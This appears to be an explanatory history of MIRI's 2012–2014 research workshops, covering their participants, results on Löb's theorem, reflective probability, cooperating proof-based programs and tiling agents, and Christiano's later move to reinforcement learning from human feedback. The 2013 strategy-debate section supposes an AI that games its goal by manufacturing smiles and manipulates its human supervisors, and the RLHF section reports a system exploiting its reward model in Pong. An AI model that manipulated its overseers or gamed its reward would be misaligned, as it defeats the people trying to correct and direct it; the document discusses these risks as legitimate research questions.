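# Participants in MIRI's early research workshops (2012–2014) and their later careers

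## What were the workshops, and who attended them?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Founded in 2000, it was called the Singularity Institute until early 2013. Between November 2012 and May 2014 it held seven small MIRI Workshops on Logic, Probability, and Reflection, where mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers and programmers spent a week or more studying how a machine could reason reliably about its own reasoning. Thirty-five people attended at least one. Some of them later became well known in AI safety, including Paul Christiano and Nate Soares. Christiano, then a graduate student, moved to machine learning and founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center in 2021. Soares, who was a Google engineer when he first attended, is now MIRI's president.

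### From outreach to mathematics

For most of its first twelve years, MIRI was not mainly a research group. Until 2004 it was one person, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and as it grew it put most of its effort into running an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, and building a readership on the web forum Less Wrong. In December 2012 it sold the conference to Singularity University, while its rationality training went to a new organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR). The slogan of Luke Muehlhauser, the executive director, was "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research." He told donors in the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* that its community of supporters was now large enough to hire researchers from.

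MIRI (2013) published its reasons the following April. It doubted that further outreach would add much, and institutes at Oxford and Cambridge had begun to do the same work with prestige MIRI could not match. But the decision was older than these reasons suggest. Muehlhauser wrote in the outreach part of MIRI's *2013 in Review* that in mid-2012, when MIRI began negotiating the sale of the conference, it had provisionally chosen to cut outreach. The April post better explains why MIRI chose mathematics.

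MIRI's goal was what it then called Friendly AI, meaning advanced AI that reliably acts in human interests. It could have spent its money on strategy (how AI will develop and what anyone can do about it) or on philosophy (what humans would value on reflection), but very few people had the background for either. A mathematician could work on a clearly stated mathematical problem without that background, and might enjoy it without sharing any of MIRI's worries. MIRI supported this with an anecdote about the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers, who read and commented on a draft result within hours of MIRI posting it. Muehlhauser gave further reasons in Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* of October 2013. He thought nobody else would start on the technical work, and he expected some strategic insights to come only from doing it.

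The draft that Gowers read came out of an experiment in November 2012, when Yudkowsky, Christiano and two Google employees, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, spent a week at the Singularity Institute's headquarters working on a single problem. The institute mostly wanted to learn how big such a team should be and whether the problem was tractable, and saw only a small chance of a significant result. The four did get one, which they estimated was enough for one to three papers.

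That success led MIRI to consider a series of workshops. MIRI estimated that each cost about $5,000, and trying several formats with many people seemed a cheaper test than hiring someone. Muehlhauser later listed three aims in the research part of MIRI's *2013 in Review*: to find people to hire full time, expose more researchers to the problems, and make progress on them.

### The problems on the table

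Much of the work started from a theorem that Martin Löb proved in 1955. It concerns formal systems, which are fixed sets of axioms and rules of proof, that are strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Such a system can express claims about its own proofs, including claims of the form "if this system proves P, then P is true". Löb's theorem is that a consistent system of this kind proves such a claim only when it already proves P. Standard arithmetic therefore does not prove all of these claims about itself, even though they are all true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, Löb found the theorem while answering Leon Henkin's question about sentences that assert their own provability. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) write it as "if S ⊢ (□P → P) then S ⊢ P", where "S ⊢" means that the system S proves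 what follows and □P means that S contains a proof of P.

The result follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem: no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency. Suppose the system proves "if I prove P, then P is true". If we add "P is false" to its axioms, the enlarged system can prove that the original one has no proof of P, which amounts to proving that the enlarged system is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, only an inconsistent system can do that. So "P is false" contradicts the original axioms, and the original system therefore proves P. Christiano and his co-authors later described this in terms of trust in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022): a proof system cannot trust itself about a statement unless it already knows the answer.

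For MIRI, this was a problem about AIs that build other AIs. An AI might be required to prove that each action is safe before taking it. If it considers building a successor that follows the same rule with the same proof system (or rewriting its own code, which raises the same issue), it cannot check the successor's future actions one by one, because a more capable successor will think of actions that it has not. It needs a general guarantee that whatever the successor proves safe is safe, and by Löb's theorem it cannot prove one. It could prove this for a successor with a weaker proof system, but then every generation would have a weaker system than the last. MIRI called this problem the Löbian obstacle, and used the name "tiling agents" for agents that could overcome it and pass their properties on to their successors. Nik Weaver, who visited on the first day of one of the 2013 workshops,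 attributed the difficulty to the need for a general guarantee. He noted in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) that the first agent has to affirm every judgement the second might make, and that approving a single action would be much easier.

The obstacle arises only if the agent reasons by proof. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents who reason with probabilities. Armstrong did not show that such agents would tile, and the 2025 paper only sketches results in that direction. Armstrong and Abram Demski both attended workshops in 2013.

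Alfred Tarski proved in 1933 that a language rich enough for arithmetic cannot define a predicate "true" that applies to exactly its own true sentences. If it could, one could build a sentence equivalent to "this sentence is not true", which would be true if and only if it was not true. This matters for a machine that examines its own reasoning, because it can hardly establish that its reasoning is sound if it cannot express "what I conclude is true". The four men at the November 2012 workshop tried replacing truth with probability, and MIRI announced their result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem.

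Assigning probabilities to mathematical statements is awkward too, because textbook probability theory assumes logical omniscience, meaning that the reasoner already knows every consequence of what it believes. A real machine will meet many statements that it can neither prove nor refute, and it needs sensible starting probabilities for them. Benya Fallenstein gave an example in *Results from MIRI's December workshop*. Suppose the evidence shows that exactly 90 per cent of the numbers up to 10^100 have some property. If a formula specifies a number in that range but nobody has checked it, the natural probability that it has the property is about 90 per cent. Demski's proposal, the best then available, did not give that result.

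The last problem came from game theory. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose once between cooperating and defecting. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation (2 points each in a common version) to mutual defection (1 point each). Game theorists had known since the 1980s that cooperation becomes possible if the players are computer programs that receive each other's source code before choosing. A program can cooperate if the opponent's code is identical to its own, and defect otherwise. Two copies then cooperate, and no opponent can exploit either. Moshe Tennenholtz later called this kind of arrangement a program equilibrium, because neither side gains by submitting a different program. But it is very fragile. Andrew Critch, another participant, pointed out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded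 Agents* (2016) that adding a comment to one copy's code makes the other defect. Simulating the opponent also fails, since two simulators would simulate each other forever. Barasz and colleagues wanted programs that could cooperate based on what they prove about each other, and Löb's theorem turned out to help.

### The series

The dates and attendance below come from the rosters in MIRI's *Research Workshops*. The topic of the last workshop comes from MIRI's February announcement (MIRI, 2014).

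| Dates | Place | Main topics | Attendance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11–18 November 2012 | Berkeley | Probabilistic logic as a way round the Löbian obstacle | 4 |
| 3–24 April 2013 | Berkeley | Several problems at once: probabilistic logic, the program prisoner's dilemma, the Löbian obstacle | 12 |
| 8–14 July 2013 | Berkeley | Löbian obstacle; probabilities for mathematical statements | 8 |
| 7–13 September 2013 | Berkeley | Decision theory | 11 |
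| 23–29 November 2013 | Oxford | Agents that reason about themselves; probabilistic logic; logical omniscience | 11 |
| 14–20 December 2013 | Berkeley | Löbian obstacle; probabilistic logic | 13 |
| 3–11 May 2014 | Berkeley | Decision theory; tiling agents | 9 (all veterans) |

MIRI brought as many problems and people as it could to the April workshop, to find out which of each were promising. It had planned for eight newcomers to join the original four for the first nine days, after which the four would continue alone, but five people stayed for the full three weeks. The later workshops had narrower topics. MIRI had expected four to eight participants at each, but every workshop after July had more than eight. Muehlhauser thought the July workshop had yielded less progress per day than the April one.

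The September participants included Wei Dai and Gary Drescher, who had attended a decision-theory workshop that MIRI held in March 2010, and Vladimir Slepnev, who was active on the mailing list that grew out of it. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute hosted the November workshop. In December the participants tried writing up their results during the workshop, because earlier results had taken so long to appear even as drafts, and they produced seven short reports.

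### Who came

MIRI counted 35 different participants in 2013, plus seven visitors who attended only the first day of a workshop. Everyone who attended in November 2012 returned in April 2013, and MIRI invited only past participants in May 2014, so the 2012 and 2014 workshops add no one to the 35. Twenty of the 35 attended only one workshop.

Yudkowsky, who was MIRI's only full-time researcher at the end of 2013, attended all seven. Christiano, a graduate student at UC Berkeley, came to five. So did Fallenstein, a mathematics student at Vienna who had moved to Bristol by the later workshops. Bárász came to four, as did Herreshoff, who had worked with the institute on and off since 2007. Three people came to three each: Nisan Stiennon of Stanford, Qiaochu Yuan of UC Berkeley, and Patrick LaVictoire, a mathematician who left the University of Wisconsin for the company Quixey during 2013. Soares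 attended the last two, in December 2013 while still working at Google and in May 2014 as a new MIRI hire, though the May roster lists him under Google. Jessica Taylor, then at Stanford, came only in April 2013. Some early records list Taylor under an earlier name and spell Fallenstein's first name "Benja".

Six others came twice. Armstrong and Daniel Dewey were at Oxford, Will Sawin at Princeton, Cameron Freer at MIT and Gregory Wheeler at LMU Munich. Critch had just finished a mathematics PhD at Berkeley and was working at CFAR by July.

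Those who came once were a more mixed group:

- **April 2013:** besides Taylor, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer science graduate student at Stanford.
- **July 2013:** Demski (University of Southern California) and Jonathan Lee (Cambridge).
- **September 2013:** Dai and Drescher, both independent; Slepnev (Google); Kenny Easwaran (University of Southern California); Ilya Shpitser (Southampton); and Andreas Stuhlmüller (MIT and Stanford).
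- **November 2013:** Catrin Campbell-Moore (LMU Munich), Ramana Kumar (Cambridge), Jan Leike (Freiburg), Bas Steunebrink (the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA) and Jacob Hilton, whose affiliation is Oxford in the roster but Leeds in the announcement from MIRI.
- **December 2013:** Nate Ackerman and Jeremy Hahn (both Harvard), John Baez (UC Riverside), Wojtek Moczydlowski (Google) and Michele Reilly (independent).

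Many participants had applied for a place. MIRI opened an application form in June 2013 and advertised places publicly. By the end of the year it had received 227 applications, excluding junk, and 47 were still awaiting a decision. It judged 60 applicants promising, and 23 of those attended a workshop in 2013. About half of the 23 had little or no earlier contact with MIRI, and they made up perhaps a third of the year's participants. MIRI had put a list of recommended courses online in March, and MIRI (2014) reported that Soares worked through much of the list in time for the December workshop.

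The participants were able but junior. Almost all were under 30 and had few publications. Fifteen of the 35 had PhDs, nine in mathematics and four in computer science. Three were assistant professors or above.

### Muehlhauser's verdict on 2013

Muehlhauser thought the year was a promising start on the three aims. Through the workshops, MIRI had found two people to hire, Fallenstein and Soares, and it had progress to show. By his subjective estimate, MIRI produced about as much public Friendly AI research in 2013 as in all previous years combined, which did not surprise him because it had barely tried to produce any before. He also believed that, counting work that was never made public, Yudkowsky alone had done far more between 2000 and 2012 than MIRI and its workshops did in 2013. Outsiders could not check this.

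The second aim went less well. First-time participants gave a median of 8.5 out of 10 when asked how happy they were to have come, and many researchers had encountered the problems for the first time. But Muehlhauser wrote in MIRI's review that this had not led to "as much independent Friendly AI work as I had hoped". He wanted more experienced participants, who would know the related results and how to write a paper. He also reported that the most common complaint from the strong researchers he approached was that MIRI's work was too informal, or too unclear to follow without more effort than they wanted to make.

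His other explanation is in some tension with the case for mathematics that MIRI had made in April, part of which was that a mathematician could take up these problems without caring about AI. Muehlhauser still believed that much of the work could be done that way, but by the end of the year he had also concluded that the people who contributed most thought of it as Friendly AI research. Others could work all day on problems very close to MIRI's and produce nothing useful to it.

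## What did each of the main participants contribute?

In its review of 2013, MIRI credited one person with each of the three lines of work it said had advanced most at the April workshop: Christiano for a framework for defining truth, LaVictoire for a framework for robust cooperation, and Fallenstein for an approach to the Löbian obstacle. Those credits are fair, but other participants found flaws, wrote missing proofs and, in one case, invented the program for which the finished paper is best known.

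### A probability that refers to itself

Christiano had the idea of replacing truth with probability, according to MIRI's *Probabilistic Metamathematics and the Definability of Truth* (2013). He brought it to the November 2012 workshop, where he, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Bárász spent the week trying versions that failed. A working version came a day after the workshop was due to end. In March 2013 the four released a draft, "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic".

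Logicians already had ways to handle Tarski's theorem. One is to define truth for a language only in a richer language, whose own truth must be defined in a still richer one. Another is to let some sentences be neither true nor false. In an excerpt in MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), the four objected that such a language provides no way to test whether a sentence is undefined. Anyone interested in self-reference also loses many useful properties along with the paradoxes.

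Their alternative gives the language a symbol P for the probabilities of its own sentences. These probabilities must be coherent: they must behave as if someone had given a weight to every possible model of the language, with P(φ) as the total weight of the models in which φ is true. They must also obey a reflection principle. For every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1.

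Here 'φ' is a code number for φ, so "a < P('φ') < b" is a sentence of the language about the language's own probabilities. If a sentence's probability lies between 0.6 and 0.7, the system assigns probability 1 to the statement that it does.

One might also want the converse, that the system is certain of such a statement only if it is true. No P can satisfy both conditions. Soares explained why in his *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* (2013), posted shortly before his first workshop. Let G be a sentence equivalent to "the probability of G is less than 1". If P(G) is less than 1, the system is certain of that, and therefore of G, so P(G) is 1. If P(G) is 1, the system is certain that P(G) is less than 1, so by the converse P(G) is less than 1.

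Without the converse, the paradox doesn't lead to a contradiction. Take the sentence "the probability of this sentence is less than 0.3". If its probability were above 0.3, the system would assign probability 1 to that fact and therefore 0 to the sentence. If its probability were below 0.3, the system would assign probability 1 to that fact and therefore 1 to the sentence. Neither is consistent, so the probability is exactly 0.3. The system assigns probability 1 to the value lying within any interval around 0.3, such as 0.299 to 0.301, but not to its being exactly 0.3. It assigns 0.3 to the value being slightly lower, which would make the sentence true, and 0.7 to the value not being lower.

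This is why the inequalities have to be strict. With ≤ in place of <, we could set both a and b to 0.3, and the system would assign probability 1 to the exact value. It would then assign probability 1 to the sentence being false, which would bring back the contradiction. An interval with strict inequalities always has some width, so the system can assign the exact value a probability below 1. The four concluded that Tarski's result in some sense comes from demanding infinite precision.

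To show that a suitable P exists, they used Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. For any coherent assignment of probabilities, they listed every true statement that places one of its values between two rational numbers. They then collected all the coherent assignments that give every statement on that list probability 1. This pairs each assignment with a set of assignments, and an assignment that belongs to its own set obeys the reflection principle. They checked that the sets meet the theorem's conditions, which guarantees that at least one such assignment exists. But the theorem provides no method for finding one, so nobody could program a machine to use these probabilities.

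The other limitation is closer to the original problem. A system that obeys the reflection principle cannot be certain that it does, because giving probability 1 to the general statement of the principle leads to a contradiction. The principle holds for each individual sentence, but an AI needed a general guarantee to trust its successor. MIRI reported that the April participants had found an improved reflection principle but had not yet written it up.

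Soares wrote that he did not yet know the topology behind the existence proof, but he and his readers found an apparent gap in the draft. Its axioms did not seem to require logically equivalent sentences to have equal probabilities.

### Programs that cooperate by proof

The paper on the prisoner's dilemma took longer and involved more people. MIRI interviewed many of them for its case study *Robust Cooperation*, whose account begins in December 2011. Slepnev and Vladimir Nesov had produced a formal model of updateless decision theory, Wei Dai's proposal that an agent should follow the policy it would have chosen before observing anything. Stiennon soon applied the model to proving cooperation in arithmetic. This inspired LaVictoire, then a postdoc in Madison, to attempt something similar for an older theory of Yudkowsky's, and in April 2012 he thought he had succeeded. The resulting agent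 is now called Masquerade.

Other researchers hardly reacted, so when LaVictoire visited the San Francisco Bay Area that July, he tracked down Yudkowsky, Stiennon and Christiano, who encouraged him. In August Slepnev pointed out that Löb's theorem created a fatal flaw in Masquerade. LaVictoire repaired it in September by having the agent move between different proof systems, and began to draft a paper. Slepnev also insisted on a proof that the agent was in some sense the best possible. LaVictoire proposed a definition of "best", but in October he noticed that Masquerade did not meet it.

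He gave a tutorial on Masquerade early in the April 2013 workshop. The participants tweaked Masquerade and arrived at modal agents, which are programs whose moves depend only on what they can prove about how the opponent acts towards them and towards simpler programs. The basic example is FairBot, which cooperates if there is a proof in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects.

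Suppose that two FairBots meet, perhaps in different programming languages. Let A be "the first cooperates" and B be "the second cooperates", with □ again meaning that a proof exists. Barasz and colleagues credit Slepnev with first showing that they cooperate. The argument goes as follows:

1. By the definition of the first FairBot, □B → A. By the definition of the second, □A → B.
2. So if □A and □B both hold, A and B both hold.
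3. Anyone who has a proof of "A and B" can get a proof of A and a proof of B from it. So □(A and B) implies both □A and □B.
4. Putting these together, □(A and B) → (A and B). Peano arithmetic can prove this, because it can carry out every step so far.
5. Löb's theorem applies to exactly such statements, so Peano arithmetic proves "A and B".

Each FairBot therefore finds the proof it is searching for, and both cooperate. Mutual cooperation wins out over mutual defection, which intuitively looks just as consistent, because FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects only if it doesn't.

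FairBot cooperates only when Peano arithmetic proves that its opponent will cooperate. So as long as Peano arithmetic proves nothing false, no opponent can exploit FairBot by defecting while it cooperates. Two FairBots can cooperate even if they use different proof systems, provided that both systems can prove enough in common. This improved on programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves.

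FairBot also cooperates with programs that cooperate with everyone, although it could safely do better by defecting. Near the end of the workshop Christiano designed PrudentBot, which keeps FairBot's condition and also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. An unconditional cooperator fails this test. FairBot passes, but Peano arithmetic alone cannot prove that it does. FairBot defects only if there is no proof that its opponent cooperates, and by Gödel's theorem Peano arithmetic cannot prove that no such proof exists, even when the opponent always defects. So for this test PrudentBot adds the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent.

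Barasz and colleagues used a deliberately silly case to consider whether it is right to take advantage of an unconditional cooperator. Someone with a cold is deciding whether to go out, and the virus could mutate into something much worse but almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, this is a prisoner's dilemma in which the virus cooperates by not mutating, yet nobody would feel obliged to cooperate in return by infecting their friends.

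LaVictoire and Bárász wanted a mechanical way to check how modal agents play each other, and Bárász and Herreshoff then wrote a program to do it. The program works from the agents' logical descriptions, so it relies on nothing else about their code affecting their moves. In December 2013 Fallenstein found that the draft had not adequately shown this, and supplied the corrections.

Slepnev never got his optimality result. Barasz and colleagues showed that for any two modal agents that sometimes act differently, a third will cooperate with one and defect against the other, so no modal agent can do at least as well as every other modal agent against all opponents. At the September workshop, Easwaran found that another optimality claim, about especially slow-moving opponents, was harder to prove than LaVictoire had expected. Herreshoff worked on a fix, but it grew so long that LaVictoire left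 the proof out.

The final version, dated January 2014, had six authors: Bárász, Christiano, Fallenstein, Herreshoff, LaVictoire and Yudkowsky. They thanked fifteen others by name, including Jessica Taylor, who was on the April roster, for comments on partial results and drafts.

FairBot is an idealisation. Before defecting, it must establish that no proof of any length exists, and a program that simply searched through proofs would never finish. A practical version would check only proofs up to some length. Barasz and colleagues remarked that two such programs would still cooperate if the limit was high enough, because versions of Löb's theorem exist for proofs of bounded length, but they did not work out the details. Critch, by then a research fellow at MIRI, took this up in his 2016 paper on bounded agents. In the abstract of his talk on the paper, he described a new theorem in provability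 logic for bounded reasoners and used it to obtain cooperation that does not depend on identical code.

The 2014 paper answered "no, not yet" to the question of whether sufficiently rational agents would cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, because real agents can rarely read each other's source code with perfect reliability and the computations might be impractically long. LaVictoire thought of the work as a toy universe for studying decision theory, much like the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournaments of repeated prisoner's dilemmas.

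### Trusting a successor

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff were working on the Löbian obstacle by the summer of 2009. They released a draft of their paper on tiling agents, about 20,000 words long, in June 2013. Bárász and Christiano helped refine the research in November 2012, and participants in the April workshop refined it further, according to the announcement, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. According to MIRI's review, the April changes were heavy and the paper took about two months of researcher time to produce.

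One of the paper's ways around the obstacle is an endless chain of proof systems, each of which trusts the next. The simplest such chain is inconsistent because the first system can shift any of its own proofs one place along the chain. By trusting the next system, it ends up trusting itself, which Löb's theorem rules out. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore attached a condition to each link, so that system number n trusts its successor only if n is not the code number of a proof of a contradiction in set theory. The systems can verify this for any particular n, so trust passes down the chain. But they cannot prove it for all n at once, which the first system would need to do to shift its proofs. The drawback is that the first system can prove that the condition fails for some n, and therefore that set theory is contradictory, which would be undesirable in a real agent.

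Fallenstein was working on the obstacle before attending any workshop. *How to cheat Löb's Theorem* (2012) responded to a talk in which Yudkowsky had presented the obstacle as an open problem. Fallenstein's best-known answer, parametric polymorphism, adds a number κ to the proof system's language without specifying its size. A new axiom allows limited self-trust by stating that if κ is greater than zero and the system proves a statement about κ, then the statement is true of κ − 1. When a successor proves that an action is safe for κ steps, its parent can conclude that the action is safe for κ − 1 steps, even though both use the same proof system. Viewed from outside the system, κ could be arbitrarily large, so any finite number of steps is possible. It is less clear what κ would represent to an actual agent.

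Fallenstein also wrote three of the seven reports that MIRI released after the December 2013 workshop. One describes a drawback of parametric polymorphism, which in one formalisation still leads to decreasing mathematical strength. Another constructs an infinite sequence of sound theories that each prove the next one consistent. Sound theories prove only true statements, so this sequence avoids the false belief about set theory. It also gives a weaker guarantee, since a consistent theory may still prove false statements. The third report connects tiling agents with the "5-and-10 problem", in which an agent choosing between $5 and $10 may prove that it will take the $5. It can then prove anything about what would happen if it took the $10, including that it would get nothing, and this can be its reason for taking the $5. Soares wrote up another of Fallenstein's constructions under the title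 "Fallenstein's Monster".

Yudkowsky's report, "The Procrastination Paradox", is about the opposite danger, too much trust. Suppose an agent's goal is to press a button at some point, no matter when. If it fully trusts its future self, it can reason every day that the button will get pressed later, and so never press it. A solution to the Löbian obstacle therefore has to allow enough self-trust for an agent to build successors, but not so much that it can put off its goal forever. Stiennon dealt with a more basic worry, whether a theory's axioms can refer to the theory itself, and showed that such definitions make sense.

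### Learning mathematics from examples

Demski and Will Sawin contributed the main result of the July 2013 workshop. It concerns how people become more confident in Goldbach's conjecture (every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) as computers check more cases. The conjecture is a Π1 statement, meaning it claims that every number passes a test a computer can carry out. It seems reasonable to want a machine's probability for any true Π1 statement to approach 1 as the number of confirmed cases grows.

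Demski and Sawin proved that if a reasoner learns Π1 statements in this way and meets some plausible coherence conditions, its probabilities for some short, true Π2 statements must end up arbitrarily low. A Π2 statement claims that for every number there is another number that passes some test together with it. The twin prime conjecture is an example, since it claims that for every number there is a larger pair of primes that differ by 2. MIRI's *New report* (2014) announced the write-up almost a year and a half after the workshop and reproduced the abstract, which states this result.

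The negation of a Π2 statement is the statement that some number exists for which a Π1 statement holds. If the negation is true, the machine's probability for the corresponding Π1 statement approaches 1, and so does its probability for the negation. If the probabilities of false negations all settled at least some fixed distance below 1, a program could sort true negations from false ones by tracking those probabilities. But computability theory rules out any program that does this for all such statements, even one that may revise each answer a finite number of times. The probabilities of some false negations must therefore settle arbitrarily close to 1, and those of the corresponding true Π2 statements arbitrarily close to 0.

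The December participants worked on a different weakness, illustrated by Fallenstein's 90 per cent example. Demski's earlier proposal could learn the overall proportion, but it gave an unchecked number a probability of about one half. In *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics*, Hahn (2013) wrote up his work with Christiano and others on assigning such probabilities. They started with a mathematician with finite memory who considers only some of the sentences in a language, along with the negation of each. Such a mathematician need not be logically omniscient.

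## How did Christiano and other participants come to work on machine-learning alignment?

### The argument of October 2013

In October 2013 Christiano was a doctoral student at Berkeley, still working on the probability framework from the first workshop. He had just given a talk on it at Harvard and was writing it up for a journal. Muehlhauser mentioned this in a conversation about MIRI's strategy. Christiano did not take part, but MIRI (2014) published the transcript the following January. Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser spoke for MIRI, and their critics were Steinhardt, Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Dario Amodei, then a biophysics postdoc at Stanford and now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic.

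Much of the argument was about whether anyone could make an AI safe by watching what it does and correcting it. Yudkowsky doubted it, because a system may behave well in 10,000 trials and then meet circumstances unlike any of them. He argued that an AI that aims at smiles will make people happy only until it can manufacture smiling faces directly. Steinhardt and Amodei found this implausible, because an AI with such a crude idea of happiness would hardly have worked at all. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would understand the difference between smiles and happiness perfectly well and still have the wrong goal. In his view, an AI can notice a false belief when its predictions fail, but nothing in the world corrects a wrong goal.

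Amodei suggested that an AI could explain each step it proposed and learn about human values from people's feedback. Yudkowsky expected such an AI to manipulate those people. Steinhardt, who disagreed with Yudkowsky about many things, accepted that using humans to supervise an AI was not yet a concrete plan. Steinhardt and Yudkowsky also had different kinds of AI in mind. When Yudkowsky suggested that neural networks had lost out to other methods, Steinhardt told him they were "the hottest thing around".

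Near the end, Steinhardt passed on a question he had heard from Christiano about how an AI with unlimited computing power could find out which utility function (a numerical measure of how good each outcome is) it should adopt. Christiano was still publishing on logic, but he was already asking how a machine could learn what people want. Steinhardt was much more excited about this question than about the Löbian obstacle. Yudkowsky said he had nothing on the subject as crisp as the obstacle. He had never thought the obstacle was a big barrier to AI, but valued it because it was precise enough for other people to start work on.

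### Why Christiano chose machine learning

Over the next three years Christiano explained his reasons on *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, with a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. In *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem* he questioned MIRI's main line of research. He argued that an AI that shares our values and estimates things as well as we do would judge the value of building a successor as well as we would, because that value is one more quantity to estimate. He concluded that researchers would probably solve the problem on the way to human-level AI, and that if they didn't, they could safely leave it to a human-level AI.

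Yudkowsky had argued in 2013 that every self-modification is a potentially critical failure, so an AI making many of them needs something nearly as reliable as proof. Christiano doubted that there would be so many. He thought at most tens of them would matter, since ten improvements of 30 per cent each make a system more than thirteen times as efficient, and by then its original design is obsolete. He also thought an earlier version could check each change by watching its successor at work.

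He also suggested a looser kind of self-trust than the reflection principle he had helped to devise. An agent could treat its own judgements like those of a wise colleague, as strong evidence that new information can overturn. If it learns that it gives a probability of 49 per cent to the sentence "I give this sentence less than 50 per cent", it can change its mind and believe the sentence. How an agent learns which sources to trust remained an open question, which he thought would take very different techniques to answer.

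Christiano made his positive case for working on machine-learning alignment in November 2016. He argued that people might build human-level AI without any new ideas about how intelligence works, probably by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a high numerical reward. He called this "prosaic" AI and gave it a probability of more than 10 per cent. Reinforcement learning needs a reward that a computer can easily calculate, so a company could train a system to maximise profit, but nobody knew how to train one to do what the company's owners wanted. Christiano argued that researchers could start on this problem at once, since prosaic AI by definition required no new ideas that they would have to wait for. He also thought that powerful AI was more likely to be prosaic if it came soon, which is when early safety research would matter most.

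Some people at MIRI thought the problem was probably insoluble. They believed that we must understand why a mind reasons well before we can trust it, and that training a neural network obscures the reason. For example, training a network to predict which mathematical statements are true doesn't teach anyone how to assign probabilities to them. Christiano answered that it is very hard to show that a problem has no solution, because the proof must rule out every method anyone might invent, and that nobody had come close to a rigorous argument. If MIRI was right, a convincing demonstration that the problem was insoluble would still be useful, because AI developers would then know that they had to hold back. I think this is a good reason to try to solve the problem, though it doesn't show that trying will work.

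Christiano and MIRI kept exchanging ideas. Taylor and colleagues at MIRI (2016) set out eight research areas for machine-learning systems and adopted Christiano's point that a safety technique must keep working as systems become more capable. In November 2017, ten researchers met for a weekend to explore where his research overlapped with MIRI's agent foundations work. MIRI's rosters list six of them at workshops in 2013: Christiano, Critch, Dai, Demski, Stuhlmüller and Taylor. Dai thought both sides were too optimistic. He expected a safe AI to cost more to design and maintain than an unsafe one, and doubted that anyone understood philosophy well enough to specify human values.

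Christiano and Steinhardt had meanwhile taken the subject to mainstream machine-learning researchers. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which they wrote with four co-authors from Google and OpenAI, listed five practical research problems, including how to stop a system from gaming its reward. It presented these as ways to prevent accidents in badly designed systems. Steinhardt had recommended much the same approach to Muehlhauser in a January 2014 conversation summarised by MIRI (2014). Muehlhauser replied that he had once drafted something similar, but that the framing did not excite everyone.

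### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Christiano finished his doctorate in learning theory in 2017 and went to OpenAI, where he eventually ran the language model alignment team, according to Filan (2021). That June he and five co-authors, including Leike and Amodei, released "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences". It gave a practical answer to a modest version of his 2013 question. People often cannot write down a formula for what they want, but they can tell which of two attempts is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes use of this in a repeating cycle:

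1. **Comparisons.** The system tries out some behaviour. A person watches two clips of it, each a second or two long, and picks the better one.
2. **Reward model.** A second neural network learns to score behaviour so that the clips people prefer get higher totals. If two clips have totals R₁ and R₂, the model's probability that a person prefers the first is e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂). Equal totals give one half, and a lead of one point gives about 73 per cent. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible.
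3. **Policy training.** The system's policy is its rule for choosing actions. Reinforcement learning changes the policy to earn higher scores from the reward model.
4. **More comparisons.** The new policy produces new behaviour for people to judge. The researchers trained several reward models and asked about the clips on which they disagreed most.

Christiano and his co-authors tried this on Atari games and simulated robots. Their best-known example is a simulated one-legged robot that learned to backflip from about 900 comparisons, which a person made in less than an hour.

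Repeating the comparisons during training mattered because, when the researchers collected them all at the beginning, the system could drift into behaviour that the reward model scored wrongly. In the table-tennis game Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played endless rallies. This is a harmless version of the problem Yudkowsky illustrated with smiling faces. Further comparisons can correct such behaviour, but only when people can see what has gone wrong. Christiano therefore also worked on ways to supervise systems whose work is too hard for a person to judge. In one proposal from 2018, two AIs debate a question and a human decides which has made the better case.

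OpenAI then applied RLHF to language models by having people compare pieces of text. "Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" (2020) dealt with summaries of online posts. "Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback" (2022), usually called the InstructGPT paper, described models trained to carry out written requests. People preferred the answers of one of these models, with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in a similar way later that year.

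### Did the workshops lead to RLHF?

Former workshop participants helped to write all three papers:

| Paper | Workshop participants among the authors |
|---|---|
| Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences (2017) | Christiano, Leike |
| Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback (2020) | Stiennon, Christiano |
| InstructGPT (2022) | Hilton, Christiano, Leike |

The rosters give little support to the idea that the workshops produced RLHF. Leike and Hilton attended only the November 2013 workshop in Oxford, one of the two Christiano missed. Stiennon is a more plausible link, since he and Christiano attended three of the same workshops, in September 2013, December 2013 and May 2014. But the two were already part of the same circle in July 2012, when LaVictoire sought them out, and Stiennon was still at Google in late 2016.

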